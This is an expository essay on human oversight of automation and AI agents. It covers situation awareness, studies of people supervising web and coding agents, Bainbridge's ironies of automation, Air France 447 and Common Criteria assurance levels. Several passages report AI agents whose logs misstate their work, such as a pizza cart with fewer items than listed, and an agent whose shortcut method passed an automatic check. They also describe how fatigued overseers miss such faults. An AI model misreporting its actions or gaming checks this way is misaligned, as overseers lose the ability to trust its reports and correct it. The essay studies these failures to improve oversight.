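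| Level | What the agent should show | Message from the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its present state, goals and actions | Speed mode, descending at 3,300 feet per minute |
| 2 | The reasons for its actions, and what constrains them | Mode changed because someone pressed the heading button |
| 3 | What it predicts will happen, and how uncertain this is | Ground contact in 55 seconds |

The reasons at level 2 are the causes of the agent's behaviour. They don't include why the designers combined two functions in one button.

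*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies the three levels to the agent itself. It proposes examining which signals an AI system detects, how it represents the task and the person's intentions, how far ahead it predicts, and how many alternatives its predictions cover. This might reveal that an agent has misinterpreted an instruction before the agent acts on it, but researchers would first need a reliable way to read those internal representations.

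*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) reports a test with 66 people who worked with ground robots. Five times per trial, they answered one question per robot at each of Endsley's levels. Their performance improved significantly after a training review, but the before-and-after comparison can't separate the review's effect from the effect of practice.

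Extra detail about an AI agent's steps can make its behaviour harder to understand, according to several studies cited in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). The paper recommends an overview that people can expand step by step. Layout can also make a considerable difference, at least to speed. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what agents had done, such as how an agent had spent its time or why a run had failed. They took 90 seconds per question with a new interface and 145 with an existing one. The runs were already over, so the study tested looking things up rather than anticipating what an agent would do.

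### Believing the agent's account

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. The agent displays its plan, each action with a short description, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, ordering a pizza, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the shopping cart contained only two.

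That participant had perceived the agent's description of the cart instead of the cart itself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem among people who supervised agents on manipulative websites. Two of the failures it lists happened because people watched the conversation with the agent rather than the website.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summaries of tasks an agent had finished. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. The summary that worked best set out what the task required.

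The researchers then built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people in the third study found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because a confident person has less reason to check again.

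### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have to judge agents in the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers plan with their agents, watch them work and review the results, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how relying on passing tests can go wrong.

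Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. The visible defect made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The solution with the silent defect passed the checks but violated a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

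Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In Endsley's terms, they correctly perceived that the checks had passed but misjudged what this meant.

Knowledge of programming seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the idea that comprehension depends on lasting knowledge, here of the code rather than the tool.

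People who fixed a silent defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62 per cent against 43), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. But repairing a defect, or waiting for the agent to repair it, also takes time, so these figures don't show that slower work would have caught more defects. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished those who caught a defect from those who missed it.

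Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. Seeing their results between rounds may have made them more careful, but they had also had practice. A visible failure may have alerted them only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues checked that task difficulty didn't explain the whole difference, but those 11 cases involved only six people.

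### Monitoring agents in a laboratory

Coding tasks like these take minutes, and people can read the code before using it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that watching an agent during a long run is exceptionally difficult. The agent changes its plan as it meets obstacles, and a small early mistake can spread before anyone has understood it. The records are also long. When researchers asked a team of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

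Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of what it does, having real control over it, and intervening in time. They think companies provide pause buttons and requests for approval but neglect the first two conditions. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The problem remains even with better agents, because people who see few failures grow complacent and may in the long run lose the skill to take over.

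The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

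The team examined records after each run and did not watch the agents continuously. So the case is good evidence that a correct result can hide a bad method, but weaker evidence about how well people monitor agents live. On live monitoring, Passi and Singh rely mostly on other research and general argument. They recommend showing the few signs that would let someone recognise a failure in time, rather than everything the agent does.

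The lead researcher on the testing project, called Ryo, used such a sign on a task where an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the labelling began.

The plot can't reveal every fault. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the program still runs without an error. Ryo could look for this fault because he already knew how the two languages count.

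## What a person must know to take over when automation fails

The researcher who plotted the fly's legs only had to notice that an agent had gone wrong. In a cockpit or a power station, the person who notices may have to take over within minutes, and what she needs to know then depends on how familiar the situation is. In 1983, Jens Rasmussen distinguished three ways in which people control a machine, which Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen's (1983) "Typical Levels of Performance" Omega*, summarises:

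- **Skill-based behaviour** is smooth, practised action that needs no conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle.
- **Rule-based behaviour** follows a stored rule for a familiar situation. The person can put the rule into words.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** starts when no skill or rule fits. The person sets herself a goal and works out from a mental model which action would achieve it.

Rasmussen illustrated all three with a flow meter on a control panel. An operator keeps the needle at its target by adjusting a valve, and after years of practice she hardly thinks about it. Then she closes the valve, but the needle stays above zero. She follows a rule she knows for this and recalibrates the meter. When the meter still shows a flow, she has no rule left and has to ask what could make liquid move through a pipe she has just closed. There could be a leak, which she can check for by working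 out what else a leak would change, such as the level in a tank further along.

Knowledge-based behaviour is slow, and people may keep looking for a rule when there isn't one. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, an operator named Frederick told the US Congress that he had taken a high reading to mean too much water, because he interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure. The reactor was losing water. His colleague Faust said that they had been trying to work out which procedure to use, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

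### Bainbridge's argument

In the same year, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with exactly this kind of work and makes them worse at it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator those they can't.
2. The operator therefore has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
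3. To take over, she needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. Something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.
4. People keep such skill and knowledge only by using them, and the automation now does the work in which they used to practise.
5. She also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which people build up slowly while they control it.
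6. Automation thus gives her a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

The most reliable systems may need the most expensive training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand. The next generation of operators would not have that experience.

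The first step is true of whatever work remains, but designers can also automate the response to a failure. The fourth step is an empirical claim, which Bainbridge supports with studies of how operators move a process to a new level. Experienced operators do it smoothly in a few actions, while beginners repeatedly overshoot in both directions. She infers that an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

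*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. This supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge better than her claim about manual skill. But the study had no record of the pilots' earlier performance, so it can't show how much they had lost.

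For the fifth step, Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this.

### Can people watch a machine that hardly ever fails?

Bainbridge cites monitoring experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

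Evidence from cars is less uniform. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes a mixed literature, in which some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when a system did part of the driving.

Bainbridge also argues that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor check. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, but that goes too far, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Some faults were visible at a glance in the plot of the fly's legs, although thinking of that plot took knowledge of flies.

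### Experiments in which the automation stops

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people take over when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then let it fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for this difficulty in taking over.

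Experiments of this kind don't all agree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that three of them co-wrote. The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps more while the automation works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each study from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with the measured results, so a negative correlation means that a measure tended to fall as automation increased.

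| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Only five of the nine studies of breakdowns found that more automation made the takeover worse. One of the other four, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and David Kaber, 1999), tested how 30 people dealt with several failures in a simulated control task. Their performance after a failure was practically unrelated to the degree of automation.

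The meta-analysis also suggests that performance after a breakdown starts to suffer when automation chooses an action as well as analysing information. Six studies compared automation with and without this added role, but only two measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The correlation between the added role and performance was −0.90, which would be a strong reason to leave the choice of action to people if more independent studies supported it.

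Participants in 14 of the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020) therefore tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. The operators worked through procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and at some point a valve failed to close. More support did not make them significantly worse at handling the failure, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

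Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve was part of the plant and the support system itself never failed, so the study did not test what happens when people lose their automation. It had only eight crews in each condition, and it measured whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the readings were. Operators also reported feeling further out of the loop with more support. These are good objections to the conclusion, but the result still shows that automated procedures need not weaken operators when the fault is in the plant and the automation keeps working.

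Better displays might help people who have to take over. Slides hosted by NASA recommend transparency, where the system shows what it is doing, to soften the effects of a failure. The meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge cautioned that an operator may learn little about a plant from a display that makes everything obvious, because people remember information better if they have had to think about it.

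### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its 2012 final report. At about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

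The captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

| What the crew could perceive | What they needed to infer | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot was off and the speed readings made no sense | The readings were wrong, but the aircraft was still flying normally | The procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold a known nose angle and engine power |
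| A message announced alternate law | The aircraft would now stall if someone kept pulling the nose up | Which protections alternate law removes |
| The stall warning sounded, the nose was high and the altitude was dropping fast | The aircraft had stalled | The signs of a stall at high altitude, and how to recover |

The co-pilots noticed much of this. They said they had lost the speeds, and one read out the message about alternate law. But they didn't carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody on the flight deck mentioned a stall, although the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

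Every airline pilot learns what a stall is, so the crew probably knew the general principle but didn't apply it. They lacked practice. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand at high altitude. The cockpit also had no display of the angle at which the wings met the air, so the crew would have had to infer it.

The stall warning was confusing. The aircraft's computers treated measurements as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action appeared to cause the problem. A pilot could have made sense of this only if she knew how the warning worked and remembered it within seconds.

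The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. He had more experience than either co-pilot, but the readings made little sense to someone who hadn't seen the start. Like the operator Bainbridge describes, he had no time to get a feel for the process. The recorders can't show what any of the three men believed, so any account of their reasoning is partly a guess.

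### Does it help to know how the device works?

If the crew had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, they would not have needed a deep understanding of the aircraft. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1984) examines when such understanding helps. Participants learned to operate an unfamiliar control panel with switches and indicator lights. One group memorised the procedures, while another first learned how the device worked through a story about a spaceship's weapon in which power flowed from one component to the next.

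The people who knew how the device worked learned the procedures faster, remembered them better, carried them out more quickly and more often replaced a clumsy procedure with a shorter one. In another experiment, where people had to discover the procedures themselves, those who knew how the device worked tried far fewer actions because they could work out which switches mattered.

A further experiment showed that the useful parts of the explanation were how the components were connected and which switch controlled which part. The spaceship story and general principles of how the parts worked did not help, because nobody could infer from them what to press. Likewise, a householder who wants to restart his heat pump after a power cut needs to know that the controller makes the pump wait after each stop, but a lecture on refrigerants would not help him.

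The device was small enough to explain completely in about a page. An aircraft has thousands of components, so someone has to choose which connections its pilots should learn, and that person has to foresee roughly what could go wrong.

### When deep knowledge is unnecessary

One solution is to design the system so that the operator never has to work out what to do. Bainbridge accepts this for several kinds of failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can carry them out without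 thinking.

The heat pump belongs to the first group. If the controller breaks, a simple circuit can open the relay and turn the pump off, and the householder only has to put on a sweater and call an installer. This works because a heat pump can safely sit idle for hours and installers are available. In a hard frost, with the householder away, turning the pump off could cause the pipes to freeze and burst.

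An aircraft cannot be safely switched off in flight, so its designers have to rely on procedures, automatic recovery or the pilots. Procedures work well for failures that someone has foreseen, including unreliable airspeed. But the crew has to recognise which procedure applies, and this can require knowledge of the system. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps. She also observes that a solution can enlarge the problem, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to human factors engineering's own reliance on training, procedures and design.

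Automatic recovery can hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then takes over a process that is already out of control. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automation also monitor for unusual corrections and fail in an obvious way.

An operator can rely on safe defaults instead of understanding the system when its designers know the possible failures well and it has a safe state in which it can remain until help arrives. The designers and the people who maintain the safeguards must then have that understanding.

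### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

AI agents combine several of the conditions that worried Bainbridge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who work with agents gradually lose the abilities they need to oversee those agents. The user has to pursue her own goal, judge each step, approve actions and foresee their consequences, while relying on a stream of text that arrives faster than she can read it. After many requests for approval, she stops reading them closely. She also practises the underlying work less, so she becomes worse at recognising mistakes.

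It also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developers count her approval as success, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make the next overseer even less careful.

This is a position paper without an experiment of its own, so its case depends on the studies it cites. They vary in how directly they bear on the claim:

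- **Colonoscopy.** A study at several Polish centres found that doctors detected precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of examinations without AI before they started using AI, and in about 22 per cent afterwards. This is the closest evidence, because it measures unaided skill. But the study was observational, so other changes during those months may explain part of the drop.
- **Essay writing.** People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote without one. Less brain activity during an easier task is unsurprising, and it doesn't show a lasting loss of any skill, let alone of the ability to oversee an agent.
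- **Software development.** Dhanorkar and her colleagues, who include Passi, found that developers become distant from the code they must review. This is direct evidence about agents, but it shows that oversight is difficult now rather than that the developers used to be better at it.
- **Personal accounts.** Several users have written that approving an agent's actions is stultifying, and a doctor has explained why he gave up AI note-taking. Such reports can suggest what to study but not how common the problem is.

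These studies are strong evidence that people often oversee AI poorly and moderate evidence that unpractised skills fade. They don't establish that overseeing agents causes skills to fade. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well people catch an agent's errors, have some supervise agents for several months while others do the work themselves, and then measure again.

The slogan is also wrong about the cause. People who delegate a task stop practicing it, whether or not they check the results. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors presumably lost skill because they relied on the AI to look for growths, and they would have lost as much if nobody had asked them to check its findings.

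Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. The difference is real, but it shows only that adaptation will be harder. They answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem by saying that a tired person doesn't read explanations carefully either.

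The proposed remedies mostly try to restore practice and attention. An overseer can write down her own decision before she sees the agent's, regularly do the task without AI, and take turns with colleagues. Employers can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether she catches them, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer might avoid this by telling the overseer afterwards which errors were planted. Planted errors also test only whether she catches the kinds of failure someone thought to plant.

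*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes a simpler test of whether an overseer could still do the job without the AI. That is a sensible minimum for a doctor or lawyer who checks routine work, but it is not enough when the system is better at the job than the overseer. For example, a grandmaster can play chess without AlphaZero but may be unable to tell whether one of its strange moves is a mistake.

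## Assurance levels that set how deeply an evaluator examines a design

Someone who buys a firewall or a smart card usually knows little about security and has never seen the design, so she relies on an evaluator to examine it. The Common Criteria specifies how much of the design the evaluator has to see.

The manufacturer supplies the evidence and usually pays for the evaluation. An independent laboratory, the evaluator, examines the product. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Buyers, often government departments, rely on that certificate. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the current generation of the standard, the Common Criteria (2022).

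Every evaluation starts from a security target, a document in which the manufacturer states what the product is, which threats it should resist, what it assumes about its surroundings and which security requirements it meets. Part 3 of the standard, which Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, IPA (2022), has translated, generally requires the manufacturer to trace each security objective to a threat, a policy or an assumption. The security target must also explain why the manufacturer chose this amount of evidence.

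Suppose the manufacturer of the heat pump controller sells a model on which an installer can change the five-minute wait from a phone. The security target lists one threat, a guest in a holiday flat who changes the wait. It assumes the installer keeps his four-digit code secret. The controller must accept a new wait only from someone who has entered the code, and after three wrong codes it must refuse further attempts for an hour. A guest would need almost 139 days to try all 10,000 codes at three an hour.

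This security target answers part of the third question by showing that the lock is there because of the guest. It doesn't have to explain why the manufacturer chose a four-digit code over, say, a physical key.

### Seven levels of evidence

At each of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), the evaluator studies a set of documents "to understand the security behaviour". In the table, a semi-formal description uses a fixed vocabulary, standard templates or diagrams, so it is less ambiguous than ordinary prose. A formal description uses a mathematical notation with rules of proof.

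| Level | Name | Design evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A basic specification of the interfaces, and the user guidance |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | In addition, a basic design that divides the product into subsystems |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | An architectural design, with more about each subsystem and all their interactions |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A modular design, and a subset of the implementation, such as source code |
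| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | A semi-formal modular design |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | In addition, a formal model of selected security policies, and a mapping of all the code to the design |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | In addition, a formal specification and a formal high-level design |

Each level requires at least as much evidence as the one below it. A manufacturer may add evidence to a level but may not claim a level if any of its required evidence is missing. The levels also cover matters other than design, such as tests, delivery and protection against tampering during development. At higher levels, the product must withstand more capable attackers, from "basic" at EAL2 to "high" at EAL6 and EAL7.

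### One lock at seven levels

The new controller keeps its count of wrong codes in memory that a power cut erases, so a guest who flips the fuse gets three more attempts. If each restart takes a minute, he can try every code in less than two and a half days.

At EAL1, the evaluator works from the product and its documents, without needing the manufacturer's help. She enters three wrong codes and finds that the controller refuses a fourth. She also searches for publicly known weaknesses and tries a few attacks. She can conclude that the lock worked as described whenever she tried it. However, she will find the flaw only if she happens to cut the power.

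At EAL2, the evaluator learns that the product has a radio link, a code checker, a memory and a power manager. The design summarises what the code checker does and how it interacts with the other subsystems. She can see that every request from a phone goes through the checker, which keeps its count in the memory. If the manufacturer built the controller this way, a guest can't bypass the checker by radio.

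The power manager clears the memory whenever the power returns. Neither of these subsystems enforces a security requirement itself, so the manufacturer may leave their interaction out of an EAL2 design. Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria (2012) requires an EAL3 design to describe the interactions among all subsystems. At EAL3, the evaluator therefore has both facts and can find the flaw by connecting them. Apart from the test results, though, she has only the manufacturer's word that the product follows the design.

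At EAL4, the design also describes modules, in enough detail that a programmer could write the code without making further design decisions. The manufacturer has to make all the code that implements the security functions available, but the evaluator examines only a sample. If her sample includes the counter, she can catch the flaw even if the design documents are wrong about where the count is. She can't conclude that the code outside her sample matches the design.

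An EAL5 design might include a diagram with one box for "ready", one for "locked" and an arrow for each event that moves the controller between them. It is hard to overlook the arrow showing that the controller goes from "locked" to "ready" when power returns. But the diagram includes only the events its author thought of.

At EAL6, the manufacturer has to prove that a mathematical model of the selected policies can't reach an insecure state. Let n be the true number of wrong codes since the last correct code or the last full hour of refusal, and let c be the controller's own count. A state is secure if n is at most 3. The proof has three steps:

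1. At the start, c = n = 0.
2. A wrong code raises both numbers by one, and a correct code or a full hour of refusal resets both to zero, so c always equals n.
3. The controller accepts an attempt only if c is less than 3, so n can't exceed 3.

If the model includes power cuts, the second step fails. A power cut sets c to 0 while n stays at 3, and the next wrong code raises n to 4. The manufacturer can't complete the proof and so discovers the flaw. If the model leaves out power cuts, the proof succeeds even though the flaw remains.

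At EAL7, the manufacturer also writes formal specifications of the interfaces and subsystems, and proves that they correspond to each other. The power manager is then harder to overlook, because it is one of the subsystems. The evaluator can conclude that the high-level design does what the interface specification requires. The proof doesn't cover the modules, whose descriptions are only semi-formal, so she must rely on the mapping and on thorough tests to connect them with the code. She still can't know whether the installer has left his access code written where others can read it.

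A higher assurance level only gives an evaluator more opportunities to notice this flaw. She might still miss it at EAL5 if she is careless, and a suspicious evaluator could find it at EAL1 by unplugging the system.

### Simplicity as a requirement

Up to EAL4, most design requirements concern what the manufacturer must describe. From EAL5, they also restrict how the manufacturer may build the product. All the parts on which security depends must have well-structured internals, and from EAL6 those internals must also be minimally complex. Part 5 of the Common Criteria describes the result at EAL6 as a modular, layered and simple design.

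The 2012 version gives two reasons for this. Well-structured internals are less likely to contain flaws, and people can maintain them without introducing new ones. They also help the developer and the evaluator understand the product. The requirement therefore helps answer the second and fourth questions, how a system works and how to change it safely. It makes the product easier to understand by changing the product itself instead of adding documents.

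The standard doesn't define "well-structured", because products differ too much for a single measure. The manufacturer has to name the criteria and argue that the product meets them, and the evaluator then analyses the product's internals. A manufacturer could choose lenient criteria, so the rigour of the evaluation depends largely on whether the evaluator objects to them.

This requirement probably explains why EAL4, according to the standard, is the highest level a manufacturer can likely add economically to an existing product line. The manufacturer can reach EAL4 by writing the missing documents, running more tests and controlling its development more tightly, but EAL5 might require it to rewrite a product that already works. If it aims for EAL5 from the start, the additional cost over rigorous ordinary development is likely to be modest, according to the standard.

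Thompson's evolved tone detector would run into trouble even earlier. It works, but nobody could write a modular design for it, because nobody can say what each cell contributes.

In practice, only products with narrow security functions that suit extensive formal analysis can reach EAL7. Ten on-or-off conditions have 1,024 combinations, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. A proof doesn't need to check each combination separately, but it needs an argument that covers them all, which is harder to find when many functions affect each other. A lock with one counter is therefore a more reasonable candidate for EAL7 than a whole operating system, whose printers, networks and games make it unsuitable.

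### Depth, security and understanding

A high EAL doesn't mean that a product is secure in general, because "security" in an evaluation means whatever the security target claims. The 2012 version states that the Common Criteria has "no fixed definition of 'security'". If the manufacturer had added the assumption that no guest can reach the fuse box, the flaw in the lock would have fallen outside the evaluation at every level. The security target also doesn't mention the compressor, so an installer with the right code could ruin it by setting the wait to zero, even if the controller had an EAL7 certificate and worked exactly as certified.

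Certifying two components separately doesn't certify their combination. If one company certifies the controller and another certifies the phone app, there may still be weaknesses where the two meet. The standard has separate levels for such combinations, but even the highest covers only attackers up to one grade above basic, because the evaluator typically has less information about the design.

An assurance level sets what the evaluator has to examine and confirm, for instance that the design fulfils every security requirement. It doesn't measure how well she understands the product. Confirming that the requirements are met takes some understanding, but nobody tests whether she can predict what the controller will do after a power cut. According to the 2012 version, examining all the code is "likely impractical in almost all cases", and it is doubtful that doing so would give more assurance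 than examining a well-chosen sample. The 2012 version also says that a complex product's module descriptions would be incomprehensible without a description of the subsystems. An evaluator therefore needs more than one level of description, as does a technician using Rasmussen's hierarchy.

Even so, the evidence has a practical use. In IPA's translation, evaluators base their testing of the product and their attempts to break into it on the understanding they gain from the design. For example, an evaluator who has read about the power manager knows to try the fuse.

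### Criticism and protection profiles

In 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. The evaluation assumed a well-managed community of users who weren't hostile, and it did not cover determined attacks by well-funded outsiders. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that a certificate with these assumptions meant little for an ordinary computer on the internet. The certificate was correct and people misread it, but the misreading was easy to foresee, because a buyer who sees "EAL4" in an advertisement is unlikely to look up the assumptions.

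A second objection is that the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason not to be too demanding. The certification body's checks reduce this problem, but they can't make up for questions the evaluator never asked.

Critics also complain that evaluations are slow, costly and concerned more with documents than with products. The standard is hard to use. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) lists corrections to the 2022 edition and its evaluation manual on 263 pages. Many only fix cross-references, but one corrects a table that wrongly referred evaluators to Part 3, which is about evidence, for information on the components for security functions.

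Partly in response to such problems, some countries have moved away from high EALs towards protection profiles. A protection profile is a list of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, rather than for one manufacturer's model. The United States now evaluates commercial products against approved profiles instead of awarding them an EAL. Under a 2014 international agreement, member countries generally recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product meets a profile they developed together. In Europe, smart card manufacturers still often obtain EAL5 or higher.

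The 2022 edition supports this approach. Its foreword, which also opens Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022), mentions evaluation activities that give objective guidelines for examining individual security functions. It also introduces "exact conformance", under which an evaluation may not go beyond the requirements the product claims to meet.

Profiles make certificates easier to compare. Two EAL4 firewalls may have been through different tests of different functions, whereas two firewalls that conform exactly to one profile have met the same basic requirements. If the profile also prescribes the tests, less depends on the laboratory. But a profile covers only the attacks its authors foresaw. If the profile for our controller did not mention power cuts, an evaluator following it exactly would confirm that the lock works and check no further. With an EAL3 design description, she might have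 noticed that the power manager clears the memory.

Protection profiles therefore suit common products whose weaknesses are well known, while deep design evidence is more valuable for a new kind of product or one that attackers have strong reasons to study. According to the standard, its levels balance assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it, so a higher level isn't always the better choice.

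### Assurance levels for AI companies

AI companies also use numbered levels, but these don't always concern evidence. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, for example, grade how dangerous a model's capabilities are and how strong the safeguards have to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system much closer to the Common Criteria. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems.

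AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all such companies. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

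The levels grade confidence in the auditors' findings. Auditors get more access at higher levels because it helps them reach that confidence, and this access can include the model's internals, records of its training and interviews with staff. The levels do not grade how well anyone understands the model. An auditor at AAL-4 might establish that a company ran every safety test it reported, on the model it sells, and reported the results honestly. Neither the auditor nor the company would have to know how the model produces its answers.

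The proposal avoids two weaknesses of product certificates, the first of which is their narrow scope. A company can misuse a model or let someone steal it before any customer has seen it, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to also cover the company's security, computing hardware and decision-making. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. An evaluator who certified the controller and concluded that the heat pump was safe would make this error.

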